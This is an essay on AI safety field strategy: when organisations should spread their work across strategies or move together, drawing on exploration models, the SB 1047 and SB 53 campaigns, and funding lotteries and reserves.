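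Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's solution is to give each agent a fixed random "seed" that determines which of the plausible views of the environment it acts on. Agents with different seeds explore in different directions, and each keeps exploring in the same direction because its seed doesn't change. As shared data accumulate, fewer views remain plausible and the agents converge. In a harder task, a search for the most rewarding route through a network, agents without diversity had a 49.9% larger loss, measured against the best possible route, than agents with seeds. For agents without commitment, the loss was 191% larger than for agents with seeds.

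The ten organisations could imitate this if each kept a fixed threshold and the thresholds were spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.95. At a confidence of 0.6, six would be on A and the field would achieve 0.72, the same as with the thresholds calculated earlier. At 0.9, one organisation would still be on B, and the field would achieve 0.89 if 0.9 was right and 0.51 if the true value was 0.3. An even spread therefore gives a little protection against a wrong model that the calculated thresholds do not, until confidence passes 0.95 and all ten organisations are on A.

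The simulations provide little evidence about model error, because the agents start with what Dimakopoulou and Van Roy call a "well-specified" view of the possibilities. They don't know the rewards, but they start with the right degree of uncertainty about them. If their shared starting beliefs had almost ruled out the best path, almost no seed would have led an agent to try it. The agents also receive clear rewards, which AI safety organisations rarely do.

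The need to adapt exposes a weakness in the threshold model, which keeps the protected minority on B whatever happens. In the simulation with the long line, agents heading for the wrong end turn round as soon as another agent discovers the answer. The two organisations on B should likewise leave if their own work shows that B can't succeed, or if very advanced AI arrives and settles the question of timelines. But they should ignore a rise in the field's confidence, since the arrangement is meant to protect them from shared opinion.

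## When is it better for the whole field to move at once?

The case for staggered thresholds depends on diminishing returns. Some strategies have increasing returns instead, so that each added organisation achieves more than the one before. A bill that falls just short of a majority changes nothing, however hard its supporters worked. Replacing the square roots in the ten-organisation model with squares gives a simple version of this:

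px² + (1 − p)(1 − x)²

As before, p is the probability of short timelines and x is the share of organisations on strategy A, which helps only if timelines are short. The table compares the two versions at p = 0.6.

| Organisations on A | Value with diminishing returns | Value with increasing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
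| 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With increasing returns, an even split is close to the worst arrangement, and the field does best when all ten organisations work on the likelier strategy. But if all ten start on B and move one at a time, the field's results get worse with each of the first four moves and don't recover until the eighth. Organisations that judged the switch by its early results might abandon it halfway. Organisations that share a threshold avoid this because they all switch at once.

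Keeping two organisations on B as insurance also no longer helps. If all ten believe the figure is 0.9 when it is actually 0.3, having two on B now lowers the field's result from 0.30 to 0.22 instead of raising it to 0.58. Two organisations are too few to achieve much on B, and their absence weakens A.

Sociologists call the group that gets a collective effort going a critical mass. In *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira describe how such a group sometimes provides the benefit itself while everyone else does nothing. They found this most likely when each further contribution adds less than the last. At other times the group contributes what is needed to get started, and many others then join in.

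Returns can also increase at first and diminish later. *The dynamics of production functions* (2010) opens with the sociologist Anthony Oberschall's account of street demonstrations. Small demonstrations have little effect, he argues, extra people matter most in the middle range, and very large crowds gain little by growing. When returns follow this pattern, a field needs a critical mass but not unanimity. If a field has ten organisations, and a bill needs six of them and a research programme needs three, nine can cover both. Putting all ten on the bill would sacrifice the research without helping the bill.

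### The case for a common demand

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 forum post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues that AI safety advocacy has not yet reached critical mass. It compares roughly 45 non-technical AI safety organisations with more than 2,500 groups in one international climate network. It adds that industry lobbyists all want less regulation, while safety advocates bring scattered requests to international meetings. The post recommends following the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which persuaded hundreds of organisations to make one demand, a ban, and won a Nobel Prize. It suggests that which demand advocates choose may matter less than whether they agree on one.

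Persuasion is part of the reason for moving together. The post cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. It therefore asks funders to stop rejecting governance projects on the grounds that another group already does similar work. But organisations that have agreed on a script are no longer independent, and a minister who learns this may give ten of them no more weight than one.

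A joint text can also lose its substance. The post describes a submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" that AI must not cross. The drafters worried that officials who disagreed with any one of the risks named would dismiss the whole submission, so they named none. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission.

The activist group PauseAI makes a similar case for unity in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, arguing that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand". An interviewee in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* says the climate movement succeeds with a looser mix of protest, shareholder activism and electoral work because everyone shares the goal of limiting warming. AI safety groups agree less about their goal, since only some want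 a halt.

In *The Flood*, Leicht, who writes about AI policy, opposes consolidation. He calls it "a risky all-in" on an agenda that might fail in practice even if Congress adopts it, and would rather have several organisations make uncorrelated bets. He also expects diminishing returns from political spending because, once a message appeals to a few politicians, more money mostly goes into expensive elections, where it attracts opposing money. For example, one network spent heavily to elect Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety laws, in a 2026 Democratic primary in New York, but an industry-backed network spent heavily to stop him, and he lost.

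The two sides therefore disagree largely about how returns change as effort grows. The CeSIA post's evidence is mixed, because a footnote says that each increase in political will brings a worthwhile improvement, which would not be true of an all-or-nothing effort. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* depends on the same question when it argues that work towards an international halt has so little funding that even people who doubt a halt is possible should support it. That follows if the first donations do the most good. But if a halt campaign achieves nothing until it is large, its small size is a reason to fund it fully or not at all.

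### When an opening is short

Staggered thresholds can also make a field move too slowly. Suppose the organisations' confidence in short timelines starts at 40% and rises by ten percentage points a year. With the staggered thresholds calculated earlier, seven of the ten will be working on legislation after two years. If a bill needs eight organisations and the political opening lasts two years, the field will miss the opening. With a common threshold of 50%, all ten would have moved to legislation after one year.

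Political openings for AI safety have been brief. In early 2025, Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that the 2023 opening had already closed. In 2023, politicians knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed experts who could explain it. Meetings with safety advocates helped persuade the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to found an AI safety institute and host an international summit. Two years later, politicians thought they understood AI, and many of the experts had been labelled partisan. A group that waited until 2025 for better evidence would have found it much harder to get a sympathetic hearing.

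But speed during an opening depends on work done beforehand. gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem* summarises the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy windows are short and unpredictable, and favour people who already have proposals and relationships. The US bank rescue of 2008 grew out of a three-page proposal that Treasury officials had drafted months before the crisis. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on more than 80 recommendations that a government commission had published nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack.

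All three of gabsherm's cases, including the surveillance law passed after the September 2001 attacks, relied on proposals from inside government, so they show less about what outside advocates can achieve. But they suggest that a field needs some organisations with low thresholds for starting policy work, which would write proposals before most others consider them worthwhile. The rest could keep to their own work and lend support when an opportunity came. The field would then have a variety of strategies early on and a brief joint effort later.

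### When agreement is good evidence

If the evidence for one strategy is strong, pursuing others just for the sake of diversity wastes effort. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano came from very different directions and ended up working on basically the same problem, how people's concepts arise. Some in the field find this convergence reassuring and see no reason for researchers to leave a promising problem just to be different.

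How reassuring it should be depends on how separately people reached their conclusions. Suppose three groups each judge correctly 70% of the time whether a strategy is the right one, and at the start both answers are equally likely. If their errors are independent and all three favour the strategy, the probability that they are right is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%

If two of them followed the third, the probability is still 70%. In the diminishing-returns model, all ten organisations should work on the favoured strategy if the probability is 93%, but only eight should if it is 70%. Wentworth's example lies between these cases, because different starting points make copying less likely but researchers in a small field read one another's work.

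A related proposal is for the field to adopt one central, public plan. Its supporters worry that separate successes may not be enough to make AI safe. For example, a laboratory could invent a reliable way to control advanced AI while nobody worked on getting every developer to use it. A public plan would expose such gaps and reduce duplicated work, even if its first version was poor. However, everyone could end up depending on the same mistaken assumption, as many people did with the informal plan of 2024. Supporters reply that the plan could reserve money for alternatives, but the people who set the reserve would probably share the plan's assumptions.

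BlueDot Impact's *What makes a good AI safety plan* takes a middle position, in which organisations do different but complementary work in a common direction. This deals with gaps and duplication without requiring everyone to change strategy, but it doesn't protect the field if the common direction is wrong.

### California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

The dispute over California's SB 1047 is a partial test of concentration. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, which covered the most powerful AI models, in February 2024. It would have required developers to publish safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, build in a way to shut models down and pay for yearly outside audits (Kohler and Klaus, 2024, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*).

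Much of the field's political effort went into this one bill. The Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode co-sponsored it with a progressive nonprofit that wanted the state to provide public computing power. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* quotes the sponsors' press release, which lists among the supporters more than 70 academic researchers, 120 employees of leading AI companies and 180 artists, as well as several large unions. The bill passed the Assembly 49–15 and the Senate 29–9, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. Governor Gavin Newsom then defeated the whole campaign by vetoing the bill on 29 September 2024.

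Supporters disagreed about what to do next. The policy writer Dean Ball, who hoped to work with them, suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. He warned against an alliance with unions and campaigners who disliked AI for other reasons. Astral Codex Ten replied that the bill had already been a compromise. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* concluded that moderation had gained nothing and that advocates should try to change public opinion instead.

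The field eventually tried several of these approaches. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener's office then revised a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow the group's recommendations more closely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Transformer reported that New York's governor proposed in December 2025 to replace the text of that state's AI safety bill with SB 53's. Illinois later required outside audits, which had been in SB 1047 but not in SB 53.

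Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, thinks the first bill had to fail so that the second could succeed. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), *Sneha Revanur on how a small team of activists helped pass…*, she says that SB 1047 familiarised legislators with the subject, built a coalition and led Newsom to convene the experts. If she is right, concentrating on one bill drew attention to the subject, which then helped a variety of later bills become law.

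However, Revanur helped lead both campaigns, and we can't know what would have happened if advocates had started with SB 53. The narrower bill might have passed in 2024 without the damaging fight. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented it as a way to write companies' voluntary commitments into law, which made it easier to accept, but supporters had said much the same about SB 1047, so this can't fully explain the different result. AI had also become more capable and more familiar by 2025. The fight also did lasting harm, because the opposition it brought together stayed together, according to Leicht in *The Night Before Preemption*. With so many changes, this one case can't show whether concentration or variety led to the bill's passage. It does show that a strategy can survive a failed joint effort if some of the members can try again in another form.

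### What a coalition can and cannot do

When Congress considered preemption, a federal law that would override the state laws, more groups had a reason to unite. Revanur describes an alliance of conservatives, bereaved mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers that has so far blocked it. These groups could work together despite wanting different things from AI policy, because they only had to agree to oppose preemption.

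The same breadth makes a coalition hard to redirect. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented a draft that would have suspended many state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Leicht says it offered in return a federal version of the strongest state rules on advanced AI. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht thinks the draft would probably have failed anyway, but that the attack will discourage other politicians from proposing compromises. He argues that most members of the coalition would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk, so safety groups that depend on the coalition can't easily accept it either.

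Agreeing on minimum demands restricts organisations less than adopting a shared strategy. In a September 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and protection for state laws. Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project signed as individuals. MIRI seeks a halt, which goes much further than the letter's demands, but Bourgon could sign without giving up that aim.

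### Telling the two situations apart

Before it moves together, a field can ask four questions about the strategy it is considering.

| Question | Favours moving together | Favours spreading out |
|---|---|---|
| What could the first few organisations achieve alone? | Very little | Much of the useful work |
| Can organisations return to their old work? | Yes, within months | No, because staff and skills would be gone |
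| How did they reach the same conclusion? | From different evidence, before comparing notes | From the same forecast or adviser |
| How do the strategies affect one another? | They obstruct one another | They can succeed separately |

The last question is the hardest to answer in advance. Two groups that ask a senator for incompatible bills may give the senator an excuse to support neither. A group that demands a halt might make a demand for audits look moderate, or it might make all AI safety groups look extreme. Advocates could ask legislative staff which has happened. Research approaches rarely conflict this way.

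The answers can also conflict. A treaty campaign may need a critical mass even though the evidence for it is weak and the staff who join it would be hard to replace. Organisations can then lend staff instead of changing strategy. Suppose a campaign needs 40 people for six months, and the field has ten organisations with 20 staff each. Two organisations could abandon their research to supply all 40, or each of the ten could lend four people. The second arrangement also gives the campaign the support of all ten organisations and leaves each with 16 people to continue its research.

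## How could a field keep its strategies varied without a central planner?

A field can gain when some members work on a strategy that most of them think is second best, but each would usually rather leave that work to someone else. *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016) treats this as a free-rider problem. Testing an unpopular option produces information everyone can use, but the burden falls on whoever runs the test. Scientists left to themselves therefore explore less than would be best for science, and funders may have to encourage them to explore more.

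Suppose 20 organisations all use strategy A, which gives each of them 10 units of useful results a year. Strategy B would give either 16 or 4, and everyone puts the chance of 16 at 30%. An organisation that tries B for a year can expect 7.6 units, which is 2.4 fewer than A gives. If B turns out to be better, all 20 can switch and gain 6 units each the following year. The expected gain from switching is therefore 1.8 units for each organisation (30% of 6) and 36 for the field. But an organisation that counts only its own results over those two years would lose 0.6 units on average by running the trial, so nobody does. Over a longer period, an organisation would run the trial if no other would, but it would still prefer to wait for another to do it.

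Organisations that cared only about the field's total would not have this problem, since any of them would give up 2.4 to gain 36. Many people in AI safety have roughly this motive, but funders still judge an organisation largely by its own results. Organisations with this motive would also still need to settle which of them should test B. If each of the 20 independently volunteers with a probability of 5%, there is a 36% chance that nobody tests B and a 26% chance that two or more do.

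Differences between organisations reduce the problem. A group of theorists who would achieve only 9 units on A would give up 1.4 by trying B and could expect to gain 2.1, so they would try it out of self-interest. A group that put B's chance of success above 50% would expect more from B than from A, so it would not see the work as a sacrifice. But neither source of variety is dependable. Comparative advantage comes from past hiring, so it mostly protects old strategies, and sincere disagreement can disappear when a new result persuades everyone.

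Access to information could in principle replace payment as an incentive. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, start from an earlier finding that self-interested agents who share everything explore too little. In their scheme, members of a group first show one another which option they tried. Only those who took their assigned turn then exchange results, and anyone who drops out must continue alone. They prove that no agent can gain by breaking the rules while the others keep them, and that the group learns nearly as fast as one whose members cooperate unselfishly. An AI safety version might share unpublished findings only with groups that had done some neglected work. That would be a bad policy for a field trying to prevent a disaster, because the excluded groups would make worse decisions.

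Free-riding may also matter less when results are hard to see. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) models players who see what others try but not how it turns out. These players no longer explore too little and may explore too much, because a player can keep experimenting to look successful and so encourage others to experiment. A policy group is in a similar position if its peers can see its campaign but not what officials tell it in private. The risk is that such groups persist with a failing strategy to look successful.

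### Portfolios of assumptions and dates

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that since nobody knew how advanced AI would work, research teams should start from different assumptions so that at least some of those assumptions would be right. Teams could differ, for example, on how closely future AI would resemble existing systems, or on whether a system built from many separately trained parts would be easier to make safe than a unified one. A line of research was worthwhile if it covered a reasonable assumption that other groups had neglected, and Krakovna defended MIRI's controversial theoretical work on these grounds. Krakovna also suggested that grantmakers might filter proposals for quality and then choose among the remaining ones by lottery.

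MIRI has since moved away from research, but this doesn't refute the argument, because a good portfolio contains some failures. A more serious problem is that Krakovna listed only technical assumptions, leaving out timelines and government cooperation. The field's later plans depended on both, and people can only diversify across assumptions that somebody has identified.

More recent proposals spread work across the dates when advanced AI might arrive. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single year. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord reads it, gave AGI only a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next and 37% later. On that forecast, if every organisation planned for the most likely period, there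 would be a 63% chance that they had all planned for the wrong one.

Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for early AI, but suspects that people already working on AI safety neglect projects that need five years or more. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He accepts that work aimed at early AI has an advantage, because fewer people are working on AI safety now than will be later.

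A commenter in a forum discussion of *broad timelines* defended the focus on early dates, arguing that worlds with short timelines are riskier and that people think more clearly about the near future. The commenter put the chance of AI fully automating AI research within five years at 50%. By Ord's calculation, a five-year project would then keep about half its value. That project would still be the right choice for someone whose best quick project was less than half as good.

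In an interview with Wiblin, Ord suggested that people specialise in different time horizons. Individuals then don't have to hedge, as long as the field as a whole does. But somebody still has to persuade people to work on the unpopular horizons, and Ord looks to funders, career advisers and movement builders to do it.

### What Wu and O'Connor would and would not do

Wu and O'Connor make three recommendations for science in general. Funding bodies should coordinate research topics and support some exploratory work. Companies should have to share their research, perhaps after a delay so that they still have a reason to fund it. Scientific communities should promote the work of marginalised scholars, whose findings other researchers tend to overlook.

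The recommendation about companies is especially relevant to AI safety, since AI companies hold back some of their findings. A delay of several years, which might suit the drug industry, would make most results about AI models useless.

Wu and O'Connor reject several mechanisms that preserve variety in simulations. Limits on communication would be hard to enforce and would keep useful results from people who need them, and they could leave a community permanently divided. A little stubbornness or confirmation bias helps simulated groups, but such habits are hard to adjust, and stubborn experts can damage public trust in science. In one model, a dominant group ignores a marginalised group's evidence and so spends longer testing poor options, which helps the marginalised group learn more. Wu and O'Connor think the harm of such injustice outweighs any benefit.

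### Money for strategies out of favour

A funder can commit a share of its budget, say a tenth, to strategies it doesn't favour. If it fixes that share for several years, the money won't shrink as confidence in the majority strategy grows. Wu and O'Connor suggest long-term grants for groups working on less favoured strategies and some form of compensation, since people who pursue less promising research are less likely to earn credit for a discovery.

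Evidence from science suggests that funders can support projects they would not usually choose without losing much performance. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes two cases. Programme directors at ARPA-E, an American energy research agency, prefer proposals that divide reviewers, with no significant loss in short-term performance. When extra public money allowed the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute to fund 165 projects it would normally have rejected, those projects' citations per dollar did not differ clearly from those of 458 projects that had qualified normally.

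How the funder chooses within the reserve also matters. A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer approve a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject, and the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used this method since 2017. Wang tested the reasoning behind it on 10,625 papers that a large machine learning conference had rejected. He supposed the conference could accept 10% more papers, and compared ways of choosing them by the citations they later received. Papers with the best average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than papers with one unusually keen reviewer, which did about as well as papers drawn at random.

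Papers on popular subjects get cited more, so this test can't show whether a lone enthusiastic reviewer is good at spotting neglected strategies. It is evidence against treating disagreement among reviewers as a sign of hidden merit. A funder would probably do better to reserve money for a neglected strategy first, then pick the proposals within it that reviewers rate highest on average. The reserve won't keep strategies varied if staff gradually relabel their favourite projects as unusual, or if every funder reserves money for the same alternative.

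### Lotteries among sound proposals

Several science funders, including the European Research Council, reject proposals below a quality threshold and draw winners at random from the rest, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). Ordinary review already involves luck. Wang cites an Australian analysis which found that 59% of 620 successful applications would sometimes have failed with different reviewers. A draw makes the luck explicit and keeps the panel's shared preferences out of the final choice.

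The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany used both methods side by side. *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* (Knoke) explains that a jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round, and staff then drew the same number by lot from all those the jury considered sound. About 60% of projects in each group led to publications, though we can't tell from this whether either method found more breakthroughs. DORA (2025), an initiative on how institutions assess research, reports that the foundation funded more projects in minority subject areas after it introduced the draw. The foundation also hoped to avoid a problem with juries, whose junior members may follow senior ones instead of arguing for their own choice.

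A lottery can change who applies for grants. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications for its small grants rose by about 70% after it introduced a draw in 2022, and that about 60% of applicants pass the quality check. In the 2025–26 round, 19% of applicants won, so a proposal that passed the check had roughly a one in three chance if the pass rate held. Researchers of Asian heritage received 17% of awards in the first years of the lottery, up from 11%, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so most of the change in awards seems to have come from a change in who applied.

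Another German funder held its lottery before peer review, so applicants needed only a short outline to enter. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* reports that 10% more women applied and 23% more projects by women were funded.

Lotteries also allow a fair comparison between winners and losers. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used a funding lottery in New Zealand to compare the output of 88 researchers, some of whom had won money (*The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*). AI safety funders could study their own grants this way, but they would need many similar projects to learn much.

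*A Principled Approach* points out that a threshold lottery can fund a weak proposal and turn down one that is clearly better. Such a lottery also tends to reproduce the mix of applications. Suppose 45 of 50 sound proposals follow the popular strategy, five follow a rival, and a funder has ten grants. A panel that shares the popular model might fund none of the five. A lottery would fund one on average, but none in 31% of draws. The funder could guarantee variety by setting aside two grants for the rival strategy and holding a separate draw for them.

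### Written triggers and review dates

Before an organisation changes strategy, it can write down what evidence would make it leave its present work and what would make it return. The two conditions should differ. Suppose its confidence in short timelines rises from 45% to 55%, falls back to 45% and rises to 55% again. With a single threshold of 50%, the organisation changes strategy three times. If it leaves only above 60% and returns only below 40%, it doesn't change strategy at all.

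Google DeepMind's interpretability team did something similar when it named developments that would bring it back to sparse autoencoders, and a reader asked 80,000 Hours to publish the conditions under which it would return to broader advice. There is little evidence about whether organisations honour such conditions. Directors can quietly rewrite them, though this is harder once they are published. A measure can also stop being useful, as when AI models approach full marks on a test and their scores can no longer reflect further progress. If every organisation copies the same trigger, they could all change strategy together.

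Organisations could also stagger their strategy reviews. If 12 organisations all review their strategies in January, a misleading result in December can sway all of them. If a different one reviews each month and somebody exposes the mistake within three months, the result can sway only about three. Timeline forecasts changed within a similar period in early 2026.

Staggered reviews delay the response to real news and give little protection against a mistake that lasts for years. They also make organisations decide one after another, which is how informational cascades form. Each organisation should therefore reach its own view before looking at what earlier reviewers chose.

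### Private estimates and a public register

Members of a group can keep their views independent by writing down their estimates and reasons privately, then publishing them all at once before any discussion. Wang's review of research on grant panels suggests that they would lose little by waiting to talk. When two panels scored the same 65 proposals, their scores after discussion agreed no more closely than the simple averages of their members' earlier scores. Another study found that discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them.

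Wu and O'Connor oppose lasting limits on communication but approve of short separations like this. Their example is the Event Horizon Telescope, whose four imaging teams used different methods to produce pictures of a black hole, compared the pictures only at the end, and found them similar. But private estimates can't undo earlier influence, so people who have all read the same forecast may write down the same number. If small groups hesitate to contradict a funder in public, a trusted third party could publish the estimates without names.

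A public register could list each project's strategy, staff, planned end date and underlying assumptions. Ord suspects that the field is betting too heavily on early AI but isn't sure, because it is hard to know all the work under way. McAleese's lists already record organisations and their topics. Adding a column for assumptions would have been more useful before 2025, when it could have revealed the field's shared dependence on the US government.

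In the 20-organisation example, a register would also let each volunteer check whether someone had already begun testing B. But registers go out of date, and groups may leave out confidential projects. Readers could also mistake a long list of names under one strategy for independent endorsements, so a register meant to reveal herding can also encourage it.

### Teams that keep a dormant strategy usable

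Two or three people can keep an abandoned line of research usable by maintaining its code and notes, watching for developments that might revive it, and occasionally training a newcomer. Keeping ten such lines usable with two people each would take 20 of the field's roughly 1,100 staff, or less than 2%.

Good people may be harder to find than money, since the work offers little recognition. An isolated team can lose touch with current methods, or defend its subject because its members' jobs depend on it. Part-time posts would help with both problems, because members could spend the rest of their time on mainstream work and move to it full-time if their approach proved hopeless. A team this small can preserve knowledge of a theory or an experimental method, but probably not the personal contacts a political campaign depends on.

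### Matching the tools to the causes

The tools act on different causes of simultaneous movement.

| Cause | Tools that act on it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The same public evidence | Staggered review dates | All organisations still respond within one review cycle |
| A shared interpretation | Reserved funding, separate lotteries, dormant teams | The majority can still be wrong, but alternatives survive |
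| A common threshold | Written triggers that differ between organisations | Very high confidence can pass every trigger |
| Influence between organisations | Private estimates before discussion | Earlier influence, and pressure from funders |

A register does not act directly on any of these causes, but it helps organisations notice that they have moved together. The shared interpretation is the hardest cause to change, because the tools listed for it only limit the damage if that interpretation is wrong. People trained elsewhere and companies' unpublished results are more likely to expose the mistake, which is a good reason to take Wu and O'Connor's other two recommendations seriously.

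### Weak work, insincere work and powerful coordinators

Groups can use the need for diversity to excuse weak work. Gross and Bergstrom (2023), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, show why funders find this hard to prevent. Funders can't observe how much effort or risk went into a project, so when it fails, they can't tell whether the scientists took a risk or didn't work hard. If funders reward only success, scientists will work hard but choose safe projects. If they pay regardless of results, they will protect scientists who take risks, but also those who do little work. When funders back a strategy that will probably fail, they can at least judge a group on what it controls, such as whether it ran the experiments it promised and reported those that failed.

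Funders also can't expect organisations to act against their beliefs. A director who thinks a strategy is hopeless will pursue it badly and struggle to recruit. Funders can instead look for competent people who already believe in it. An organisation can sincerely prepare for the less likely case only because the likelier one is crowded, as in the ten-organisation model. But it should explain this publicly, or its peers may assume it thinks that case is the likelier one. If no competent group thinks a strategy is worth even a small effort, the field should probably drop it.

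Wu and O'Connor rely heavily on funding bodies for coordination, but they acknowledge that experts often disagree about which theories are promising, so even a well-informed funder may not know what to explore. If one fund paid for all the minority strategies, all of them would also be exposed to the risks of depending on the same funder.

Several funders could keep the field's strategies varied by publishing their plans before they commit money, then each choosing some projects that the others had left out. They would also need to announce their second choices, since two funders that saw the same gap might both try to fill it. They could keep separate copies of the register of plans and use their own categories, so that one editor's view of the field did not decide which gaps everyone saw.
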